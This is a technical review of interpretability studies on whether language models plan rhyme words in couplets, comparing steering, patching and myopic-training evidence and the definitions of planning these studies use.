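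A researcher could choose ten target words that each end fewer than 1% of unsteered lines and are about equally common in English. Steering towards each word in turn and measuring how often lines end in each of the ten gives a table of 100 rates. If each vector encodes a specific word, that word should end far more lines under its own vector than under the other nine. Some of the targets should be words that can't follow the original middle words, as "green" can't follow "like a starving". The model then has to change the middle words to produce a grammatical line, and a line ending in "like a starving green" would show that it had not prepared for the word. The targets should also differ in subject, so that a general push towards animals or food isn't mistaken for a specific plan.

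To check that steered lines are fluent, Nainani and colleagues suggest limits on repeated tokens and on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. But a simple limit on perplexity could reject good evidence. A fluent line about books that ends in "rabbit" is improbable because "rabbit" was an unlikely ending. It would be fairer to ask the unsteered model to write lines that end in "rabbit" and use the perplexity of those lines as the standard. Human judges could also read steered and requested lines without knowing which are which. Researchers should count garbled lines as failures, for the same reason that a regeneration test should keep the lines that fail to rhyme.

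Researchers usually try several layers, positions and strengths before they find one that works. Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position with the largest effect, Hanna and Ameisen set their rhyme steering by a manual search, and Nainani and colleagues accepted a plan if any of several strengths met their criteria. If steering did nothing and a researcher tested 40 layers at two positions, with 1,000 lines for each combination and a baseline of 50%, the best of the 80 results would exceed the baseline by almost 4 percentage points on average, assuming the results were independent. Chance could not explain a word going from almost no lines to 70% of them, as in the poems with "rabbit" and "green", but it could easily explain a small shift in the middle words. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer, position, strength and scoring rule on one set of poems, then running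 the test once on poems that played no part in the choice.

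## Why studies of the same rhyming task reach different verdicts

Researchers have given language models the first line of a couplet, looked for a plan, and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets, and Nainani and colleagues find none when Gemma 2 2B answers the carrot line. Ma and Rui found that only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma 3 27B, relies on the line break.

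| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Comparison | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word change the last word and the words before it | The same change at other positions | Plans, at the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme family, and the middle words lead to that family | Other rhyme families | All plan |
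| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Rhyme features change the rhyme, and the new middle words suit it better | The original middle words | Larger models plan forward, with little backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, one couplet | A feature for one later word changes the next token and a further middle word, and its removal removes the word | The same features at the last position | Improvises |
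| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Swapping the hidden state at one position changes the rhyme | The last word of the first line against the line break | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break |

The same model could produce all four verdicts on open models. Suppose it represents the sound "-ight" at the last word of the first line and attends to that word while writing the second line, and the sound slightly influences the middle words. Steering at the last word of the first line would change the rhyme, and the middle words would lead to the right rhyme family a little more often than chance, so the model would count as planning by the standard of Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen would find forward planning and hardly any backward planning. Nainani and colleagues would find no feature for a particular later word, and Ma and Rui would find no effect at the line break.

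### Swapping the state at the line break

Ma and Rui's probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in all three model families they studied. To find out which models use that information, they used activation patching with five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair differ only in the last word, and those words have nearly the same meaning: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", "fright" and "fear". Swapping them changes the rhyme but barely changes the subject, which removes much of the concern that topic explains the results.

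Ma and Rui had the model continue the first version of the line, but replaced its hidden state at one position and one layer with the hidden state from a run on the second version. The swap succeeds if the new line rhymes with the second version's last word. For example, after "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a swap at the last word produced "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". They tested every layer at both the last word and the line break, drawing 20 samples per pair, or 100 lines for each combination of layer and position.

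In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, swaps at the last word worked very well in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30. Swaps at the line break started to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the rhyme word, which determines the rhyme up to about layer 30, to the line break, which determines it after that.

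No other model showed a handoff. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, swaps at the last word worked at every layer and swaps at the line break almost never did. Swapping all the layers at once made no difference to this picture:

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
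| Qwen-3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The line-break figures for the other 13 models all lie between 0% and 7%. Even the 7% may be chance, because Qwen-3 0.6B hardly responds to a swap at the rhyme word and so is unlikely to be using a copy of the rhyme stored at the line break. These small numbers should be compared with how often unpatched lines happen to end in the second rhyme.

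Ma and Rui used two controls to test whether any disturbance would change the rhyme. They replaced the state with zeros or with the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared, but they ran these controls at the last word, not at the line break. They also repeated the main experiment with steering vectors averaged over 100 first lines per rhyme family. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had no effect.

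The patching experiment provides little evidence about backward planning. Both prompts in a pair already contain the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so patching can't change how the line begins. Ma and Rui score only the rhyme at the end and don't test whether the words in between lead up to it.

### Five attention heads

If the line break in Gemma 3 27B holds the rhyme, attention must have carried it there from the last word. Each layer has many attention heads, which can draw on different earlier positions. Ma and Rui first swapped the output of one head at a time at the line break, which had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three heads put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word.

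Swapping the outputs of the top three heads together still did almost nothing. Swapping the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines, about three-quarters of the 63% from swapping the whole state. The fourth and fifth heads may matter most, or the rhyme may switch only when enough heads carry the new sound. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Ma and Rui added heads in order of attention weight.

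A stricter version isolates the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. Ma and Rui ran the first version of the line with only the state at the last word swapped, and recorded what each head delivered to the line break. They then put those outputs into a fresh run with nothing else changed. Replacing the outputs of the five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, made the model produce the new rhyme in 57% of lines. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads never produced it, and neither did swapping feed-forward outputs at the line break. The random heads provide the control for disturbance that was missing at this position.

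The exact number of heads, five, is less certain than the route. Sets of five to nine heads gave rates between 44% and 57%, and with five pairs of lines these differences could easily be noise. But the layer depths fit the route well. The heads are in layers 28 and 30, the last word loses its influence around layer 30, and the line break has its greatest influence at layer 33.

### Changing a plan, or changing the word to rhyme with

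Swapping the state at the last word changes the rhyme in nearly every model of reasonable size, but it is hard to say what the swap alters. Suppose a researcher replaces the state at "fright" with the one from "fear", and the next line ends in "appear". The swap may have changed a plan the model had already made. Or the model may have had no plan and chosen "appear" only when it reached the end of the line, using the swapped state as the word to rhyme with.

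In the earliest layers, the model has done little more than look up the word, so the swap is close to editing the text. If someone typed "fear" and the model rhymed with it, that would not be evidence of planning. Several of Ma and Rui's example successes at the last word come from layers 0 to 2.

The line break is different because it has no sound of its own. A swap there can change the rhyme only if the model has already moved information about the rhyme to that position and retrieves it from there at later positions. The task doesn't require this, since the model can still attend to the rhyme word throughout the second line. An effect at the line break therefore shows that the model has done some work in advance.

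The five heads may only be copying the sound "-ear" one or two tokens to the right. Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features at the line break stood for "rabbit" and "habit", words that don't appear in the first line. Ma and Rui's swaps changed the sound and the likely rhyme words together, so they can't show whether the model represents the sound or the words at the line break.

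A model could also plan without using the line break. At the last word of the first line, attention already reaches the whole line, so a model could work out "night" there and store it in the later layers, where positions in the second line can read it. Swaps at the last word still work in the late layers of Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which fits such a plan and a stored sound equally well. A model could also spread a plan over several positions, so that changing one leaves enough of the plan intact in the others.

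Maar and colleagues have a partial answer to the objection about the last word. Their steered lines still led to the new rhyme family when the model no longer had access to the first line, so steering had changed the middle words in a way that favored the new rhyme. A model that used the rhyme word only at the end wouldn't produce this result, but one that used it at every step might, without ever selecting an ending in advance.

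Hanna and Ameisen traced this kind of late lookup in the larger Qwen-3 models. Partway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line make the model attend to the end of the first line and pick up the features for its sound. When they strengthened these end-of-line features early in the line, the models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens sooner. When they reversed the features, fewer than 20% of the couplets that had originally rhymed still did in the same models. So these models mostly retrieve the rhyme when they are about to need it, which explains why changing the rhyme word works so well in them.

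The timing of an intervention could show whether the model plans the rhyme early or only looks back at the rhyme word late in the line. A researcher could substitute the state from "fear" while the model writes the first half of the second line, then restore the state from "fright". If the line still ends in a rhyme for "fear", the model had committed to that rhyme early. If it ends in a rhyme for "fright", the model either had no plan or dropped it when it looked back at the rhyme word. A regeneration test on the first half would help to tell which.

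### Which models can be steered at the line break

The two largest studies agree on this point. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-trained versions. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so their finding of "only Gemma 3 27B" is compatible with these results.

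In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at those words and again at the line break after a couplet's first line. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was consistently inactive at the break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active at the rhyme word, but it responds no more strongly to the line break than to words with a different sound.

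Gemma 2 9B also complicates the idea that this mechanism appears once a model is large enough, because it has the mechanism while the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Ma and Rui allow that architecture may matter as well as scale, but don't settle what sets Gemma 3 27B apart. Tokenization may also contribute, since Gemma treats a comma and a line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. It can't be the whole reason, because the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize the text in the same way and show no effect.

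Even the models that use the line break do not depend on it entirely. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed and wrote lines that led to the rhyme when Maar and colleagues blocked later words from attending to the line break but not to other tokens. The swap experiments suggest that, in the later layers, the line break has more influence than the rhyme word when both are available. The blocking experiment suggests that the model can use the rhyme word when the line break is unavailable. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally takes its rhyme from the line break or does so only when a patch puts a rhyme there.

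Nobody has published the matching test for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that the planned-word features were active only at the line break, but Maar and colleagues point out that that study did not analyse the last word of the first line. Haiku may use both positions, as Gemma 2 9B does.

### One word or a whole rhyme family

Lindsey et al. and Nainani et al. looked for representations of particular words. The other three studies counted any word with the right sound. Researchers find planning more often with this easier standard, as one would expect, because the first line supplies the sound while the model has to choose the word.

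Maar and colleagues saw this in their own models, where steering moved Gemma 2 9B between rhyme families far more easily than between "night" and "light". They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models. If so, the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for small open models do not contradict each other. Extending the "night" and "light" test to Qwen and Llama, with the steering at the last word, would also help with the dispute above. The two words rhyme, so a shift between them would mean that the rhyme word's position holds information beyond the rhyme sound.

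### Choosing the position after seeing the results

Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position with the largest effect. This inflates their steering rates only slightly, but it changes which models count as steerable. All 23 models can be steered at some position, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B can clearly be steered at the line break.

Ma and Rui also picked a best layer, layer 33, but their result doesn't depend on that choice, because swapping at all layers at once gave a similar rate, 67%. For the other models, the confidence interval for the rate at the line break never extended above 21%, even at the best layer.

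### Five pairs, or one couplet

Five pairs of first lines is a small sample, however many times the model completes each. Ma and Rui account for this by resampling whole pairs when they compute their intervals, but with so few pairs, that method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A rough correction based on the t distribution widens the interval for layer 33 from 48–78% to about 39–87%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists in Gemma 3 27B, especially as two studies found it with different first lines.

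Nainani and colleagues' negative result for Gemma 2 2B rests on one couplet, so the model may still plan in others. If it planned in half of its couplets, roughly the share of poems in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for planned words, a test on one couplet would miss the planning half the time. With five independent couplets, the chance of missing it would fall to about 3%. Jacopin's steering result in four small models is consistent with the Gemma result, which makes it more plausible that models of this size generally improvise.

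Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines, so a shortage of poems can't explain why they found so little backward planning.

### What the features leave out

Three of the five studies depend on features, and a search for features can find only what the auxiliary network has learned to represent. Nainani and colleagues studied the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B using features trained on the base version. Those features also describe only the outputs of the feed-forward networks. In Gemma 3 27B, attention carried the rhyme to the line break, and swapping feed-forward outputs there had no effect. If a smaller model carried a rhyme the same way, a search of these features could miss it, unless a later feed-forward network turned it into a feature. Requiring each feature to point to one later word would also exclude a feature for a sound.

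In Qwen-3, it is hard to find all the features for a rhyme. These models represent a sound like "-ayed" in parts, with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying such features seldom picked a wrong one but missed many. Any feature they missed would keep promoting the old rhyme while they steered towards the new one. This may be why their steering succeeded about 40% of the time in the larger models, while Maar and colleagues, who steered with averages instead of features, usually reached the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Weak steering would also have a weak effect on the middle words, so some of the missing backward planning may be due to the steering method.

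Averages have the opposite fault, since they can carry the subject of the lines along with the sound.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

The definition of planning determines whether a sound counts as a plan, and whether a model is planning if it repeatedly attends to the rhyme word and adjusts its next word each time. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, a forum post that sorts earlier studies by what they mean by planning, treats these as separate scales, one from vague to specific and another from deciding once to deciding again at every step. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to be closer to having a specific plan and deciding once, while the Qwen-3 models seem closer to having a vague plan and deciding again at every step.

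Whether a model counts as planning depends on how planning is defined. Ma and Rui call a position a "causally active planning site" if swapping its state changes the rhyme. Taken literally, this makes the last word of the first line a planning site in most of their models, even at layer 0, where the swap does little more than change the word. Yet they describe those models as only conditioning on the rhyme word. That verdict follows if a plan must be located somewhere other than the word it rhymes with. This requirement is sensible, but their definition doesn't include it.

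One open factual question is how far the middle words in Qwen-3 8B and 14B prepare for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' test hides the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen's leaves it visible. The two tests imply different amounts of preparation, and nobody has yet run both on the same couplets. Another open question, which would be easy to answer, is what Gemma 2 2B does with other first lines.

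## Whether controlling for probability can remove the plan itself

A model that plans to end a line in "rabbit" should also give "rabbit" a high probability. Most of the controls described so far treat a word's probability as a rival explanation to planning. If the word is likely because the model plans to use it, a researcher who subtracts that probability may subtract the plan as well.

### Causes and effects of a plan

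Suppose a model plans the carrot couplet. The first line leads it to represent "rabbit" at the line break, and this representation leads it to write "His hunger was like a starving". Those words make "rabbit" very likely at the last position, and the software picks it. The probability at the last position is therefore a step between the plan and the word.

Statisticians call such a step a mediator. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that researchers should control for a common cause of two things, because it can make them go together even if neither affects the other. They should not control for a mediator when measuring the whole effect, because this blocks the effect. The carrot and the rhyme are common causes here because they may lead the model to form a plan and also make "rabbit" likely at the end of the line without one. Researchers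 should therefore hold the first line fixed, but the middle words and the probability that follows from them come after the plan.

In the earlier invented example of backward planning, suppressing the "rabbit" features changed only the middle words, which lowered the share of lines ending in "rabbit" from 52% to 10%. After the middle words "like a starving", "rabbit" follows 80% of the time whether or not the features are suppressed. A researcher who compares only lines with the same middle words would therefore conclude that the plan has no effect, even though it raises the share of lines ending in "rabbit" by 42 percentage points.

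Holding the last-step probability itself fixed would hide every kind of plan. The software picks the last word using only that probability, so a plan can affect the word only by changing the probability. The epidemiology paper *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which an effect acts entirely through one mediator and controlling for that mediator gives an estimate of exactly zero.

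The error can also exaggerate an effect. Smit and colleagues simulated a population in which higher education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised the risk in other ways. Controlling for smoking removed the protective effect and inflated the estimate to 13 points. Steering experiments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that steering towards "green" garbles half of the lines and makes 60% of the rest end in "green". None of the garbled lines end in "green", so the true rate is 30%, but a researcher who looks only at fluent lines will report 60%.

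Controlling for a variable that only reflects the mediator causes a milder version of the problem because, as Cinelli and colleagues point out, it partly controls for the mediator. The n-gram baseline in the ladder of baselines is such a variable, because it depends on the last few middle words.

The objection has less force against interventions. If a researcher suppresses the "rabbit" features and leaves the first line alone, the unsteered model is the comparison group. It ends 52% of its lines in "rabbit", a figure that already includes whatever the plan contributed, and the fall to 10% measures the effect of the suppression. The full-context baseline is a problem when there is no intervention, because the model's rate and the baseline are then both 52%, leaving no difference to attribute to planning.

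### Looking for a baseline without the plan

One reply is to take the probability from outside the model, using an n-gram model, a smaller language model or human guesses. This assumes that the outside source doesn't plan but otherwise has the same information as the model. An n-gram model given only the end of the first line has no information about rhyme, so its baseline is too low and ordinary rhyming will look like planning. A smaller language model has more information, but it may rhyme badly or favor other words, as Gemma 2 2B favored "habit". It may also plan, since Maar and colleagues report planning in models with only 1 billion parameters. People are good at guessing the ending, but someone asked to finish a couplet will probably think of the rhyme first, so their guesses include planning and the baseline is too high. Word counts from poems also reflect the poets' planning.

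Another reply is to keep the model and remove the rhyming goal, for example by changing "had to grab it" to "had to seize it". This assumes that the change removes the plan and nothing else. But the word "carrot" alone may lead the model to plan a line about a rabbit, so the baseline may still contain a plan. The change also removes the rhyme that an improvising model would use to choose the last word, so "rabbit" becomes less likely even if the model never planned. These errors bias the estimate of planning in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

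Removing the goal works better when the researcher measures the middle words. The regeneration test does this, and it takes its chance level from lines written for other rhyme families. If a model improvises, the rhyme it needs doesn't influence its middle words, so lines written for other families should lead to "-ight" as often as lines written for "-ight", unless the families also differ in subject.

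The third reply is to compare target words with equal baseline probabilities. Suppose that the context alone gives "night" a probability of 40% in one poem, while in another the context gives "rabbit" 10% and a plan adds 30 points. Both words have a measured probability of 40%, so they count as matched, and the comparison misses the plan's contribution. For this reason, Smit and colleagues count matching as a form of control. Matching can also create a false pattern. Because the plan and the context both raise a word's probability, the planned words in a matched set will tend to suit their context less well.

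Matched words are still useful if the researcher measures something other than their probability, such as the effect of suppressing each word's features at the line break. This should reduce "rabbit" to 10% and leave "night" at 40%. Because both words start at 40%, their starting probabilities can't explain the difference.

A variant is to use only targets that the model would almost never write. The targets in Jacopin's steering experiments had baselines between about three in 100 million and one in a million, so controlling for the baseline could not remove an existing plan to write them. But such a test can show only whether a model follows a plan that the researcher inserts. Tiny baselines also make weak effects look strong. In one of these experiments, steering made the target 157 times more likely, but its probability was still only 4.5 in a million, so Jacopin reports the absolute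 probability next to each ratio.

### Training a model not to prepare

The ideal baseline would be a model with the same size, design and training text but no reason to prepare for later words. Wu, Morris and Levine built something close to this in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, which predates the work on couplets. They wanted to measure how much of the information used at later positions comes from pre-caching, which is preparation for those positions, and how much comes from breadcrumbs, which are a by-product of predicting the next token.

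Training can produce pre-caching because of how it adjusts a model's weights. The model uses the same weights at every position, and each position has its own loss, which is high when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. Treating the weights as if each position had its own copy, the training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂(loss at position *j*) / ∂(weights at position *i*), for all *j* ≥ *i*

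The terms with *j* = *i* train position *i* to predict the next token, while the terms with *j* > *i* train it to compute things that later positions can use. Myopic training removes the terms with *j* > *i*. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but those states are not trained to be useful to them. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one is called the myopia gap, and a large gap is evidence of pre-caching.

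Wu and colleagues first tried a task that is very hard without preparation. At each position *n*, a small two-layer model receives a random number *x*ₙ and a signal that selects one of two answers:

- with probability 1 − *p*, the answer is *x*ₙ itself;
- with probability *p*, it is sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀).

The value sin(10*x*ₙ) can help only at the ten positions after *n*. A model that computes each sine in advance only has to add ten stored values later, while a model that doesn't has to compute all ten sines in its last layer.

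The ordinary models computed the sine in advance, and a linear probe could read it after the first layer. The probe could not have computed it from the input, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear correlation. This control is cleaner than those in the couplet studies, where a probe can predict the rhyme fairly well from the word to rhyme with. The ordinary models' loss was below 0.1 for all four values of *p*, while the myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines even with *p* = 0.01, when about 90% of them are never needed.

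Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained for the next token only, but reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model typically gives the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic one. But the myopic model gets 94% of the benefit that the ordinary one gets from reading earlier positions. The third version tests whether the gap is small only because the ordinary model loses much accuracy on the next token and regains it on later ones. It beat the ordinary model by only 0.02, so that loss is small. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what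 GPT-2 does.

They then fine-tuned open Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap grew with size. Because these models had already had ordinary training, the experiment measures how much a model loses when it has to unlearn preparation. A model that had never learned to prepare may perform differently.

In a multiplication task, the researchers padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten digits. A model can use the positions of these zeros for extra computation, but that computation doesn't help it predict the next zero. The ordinary model improved with padding and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right. Padding reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%.

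None of this shows whether a model plans its rhymes. Rhymes make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so even perfect planning of every couplet would hardly change the average loss. A myopic model might also plan. Poets often choose the start of a line to suit its ending, so a model trained on their poems can predict the very next word better if it represents the likely rhyme. Myopic training would reward that representation, so we can't assume that a myopic model is a baseline without plans.

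### Evidence since 2024

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn describe a third way for such features to arise, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns where the feature helps predict the next token can also appear where it doesn't. A "rabbit" feature may therefore appear at a line break because the model learned to compute it for other places, where "rabbit" is about to come up.

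Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap than the one in GPT-2. In tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. Features for simple grammar survived myopic training almost unchanged, so the models seem to need pre-caching for something else. Part of the difference in the gap may come from a stricter form of myopic training. Wu and colleagues let a later position train the weights it uses to read earlier hidden states, while Rofin and colleagues also blocked the training signal to those weights. The stricter form makes it harder for a model to learn to use earlier text.

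For Gemma 2 2B, which they could not retrain, Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and computed

*Q* = (total change in the predictions of later tokens) / (change in the prediction of the next token)

A high *Q* suggests pre-caching. The earlier finding that features that look pre-cached contribute less to predicting later tokens relies on *Q*, and Rofin and colleagues call that finding strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a plan that shapes the next word also changes the next prediction, which lowers the plan's *Q* and can make a backward plan look like a breadcrumb.

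Other work suggests that preparing for later tokens can make a model worse at predicting the next one. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, inserted an extra step after every token, so that one hidden state could predict the next token and another could hold information for later. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, and the improvement grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at about 1.7 billion. A version with the extra step but no separation improved less, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. *LightMTP* (2026) measures the trade-off directly in models trained to anticipate several tokens. Its "anticipation cost" is the drop in next-token performance divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. At the scale tested, adding more information about later tokens eventually made next-token prediction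 worse. Both results concern any information that might be useful later, such as the subject of a paragraph, so they provide little evidence about whether a model selects a target word.

### What counts as planning

Whether any of these findings is evidence of planning depends on the definition. Take two of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, "The capital of Texas is Austin" and the sentence that ends in "an accountant", and assume that in each case the model needs an early representation of the last word to write it:

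| Standard for planning | "Austin", represented at "Texas" | "accountant", represented at "is" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is useful later | Yes | Yes |
| It is useful later and irrelevant to the next word (pre-caching) | Yes | No |
| It causes the model to write the target later | Yes | Yes |
| It also shapes the middle words | No | Yes |

The answers for pre-caching are the opposite of those in the last row. "Austin" does not help predict "is", so it counts as pre-caching but does not shape the middle word. "Accountant" immediately helps the model choose "an", so it is a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition and a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's. A result that favours breadcrumbs is therefore not evidence against backward planning.

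The best argument for counting any information that is useful later as a plan is that a plan need not be for one word. A model might prepare the structure of a proof or the mood of a story, which tests built around a target word would miss. It might also keep both "rabbit" and "habit" available and write only one, which is the branch awareness that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues look for. The weakness of this standard is that it would count almost any memory of the text so far as a plan.

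Those who require a causal representation of the target, as Ma and Rui do for their planning sites, can reply that a plan has to affect the output. This standard excludes information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. It doesn't require the middle words to change, so it still allows for a plan when the most natural middle words already lead to the target. Similarly, someone who decides to drive to Austin has made a plan even if only one road goes there. But the effect has to start well before the target, because an effect next to the output may only reflect that proximity. Jacopin found that steering with random features also had its greatest effect there, though a much smaller one.

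The strictest position requires the representation to shape the middle words as well. Nainani and colleagues state that this is a working assumption. One argument for it is that planning ordinarily means choosing steps because they lead to a goal, and a model that just stores "Austin" until the word is due has not chosen any steps. This standard also separates planning most clearly from improvisation, since an improvising model has no target that could influence the earlier words.

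The choice of standard also determines which controls are legitimate. If a stored answer counts as a plan, a researcher can hold the middle words fixed and check whether changing the early representation still changes the last word. But if a plan must shape the middle words, holding them fixed removes the evidence. Maar and colleagues explicitly require this influence, counting backward planning as successful only if the middle words raise the probability of the target.
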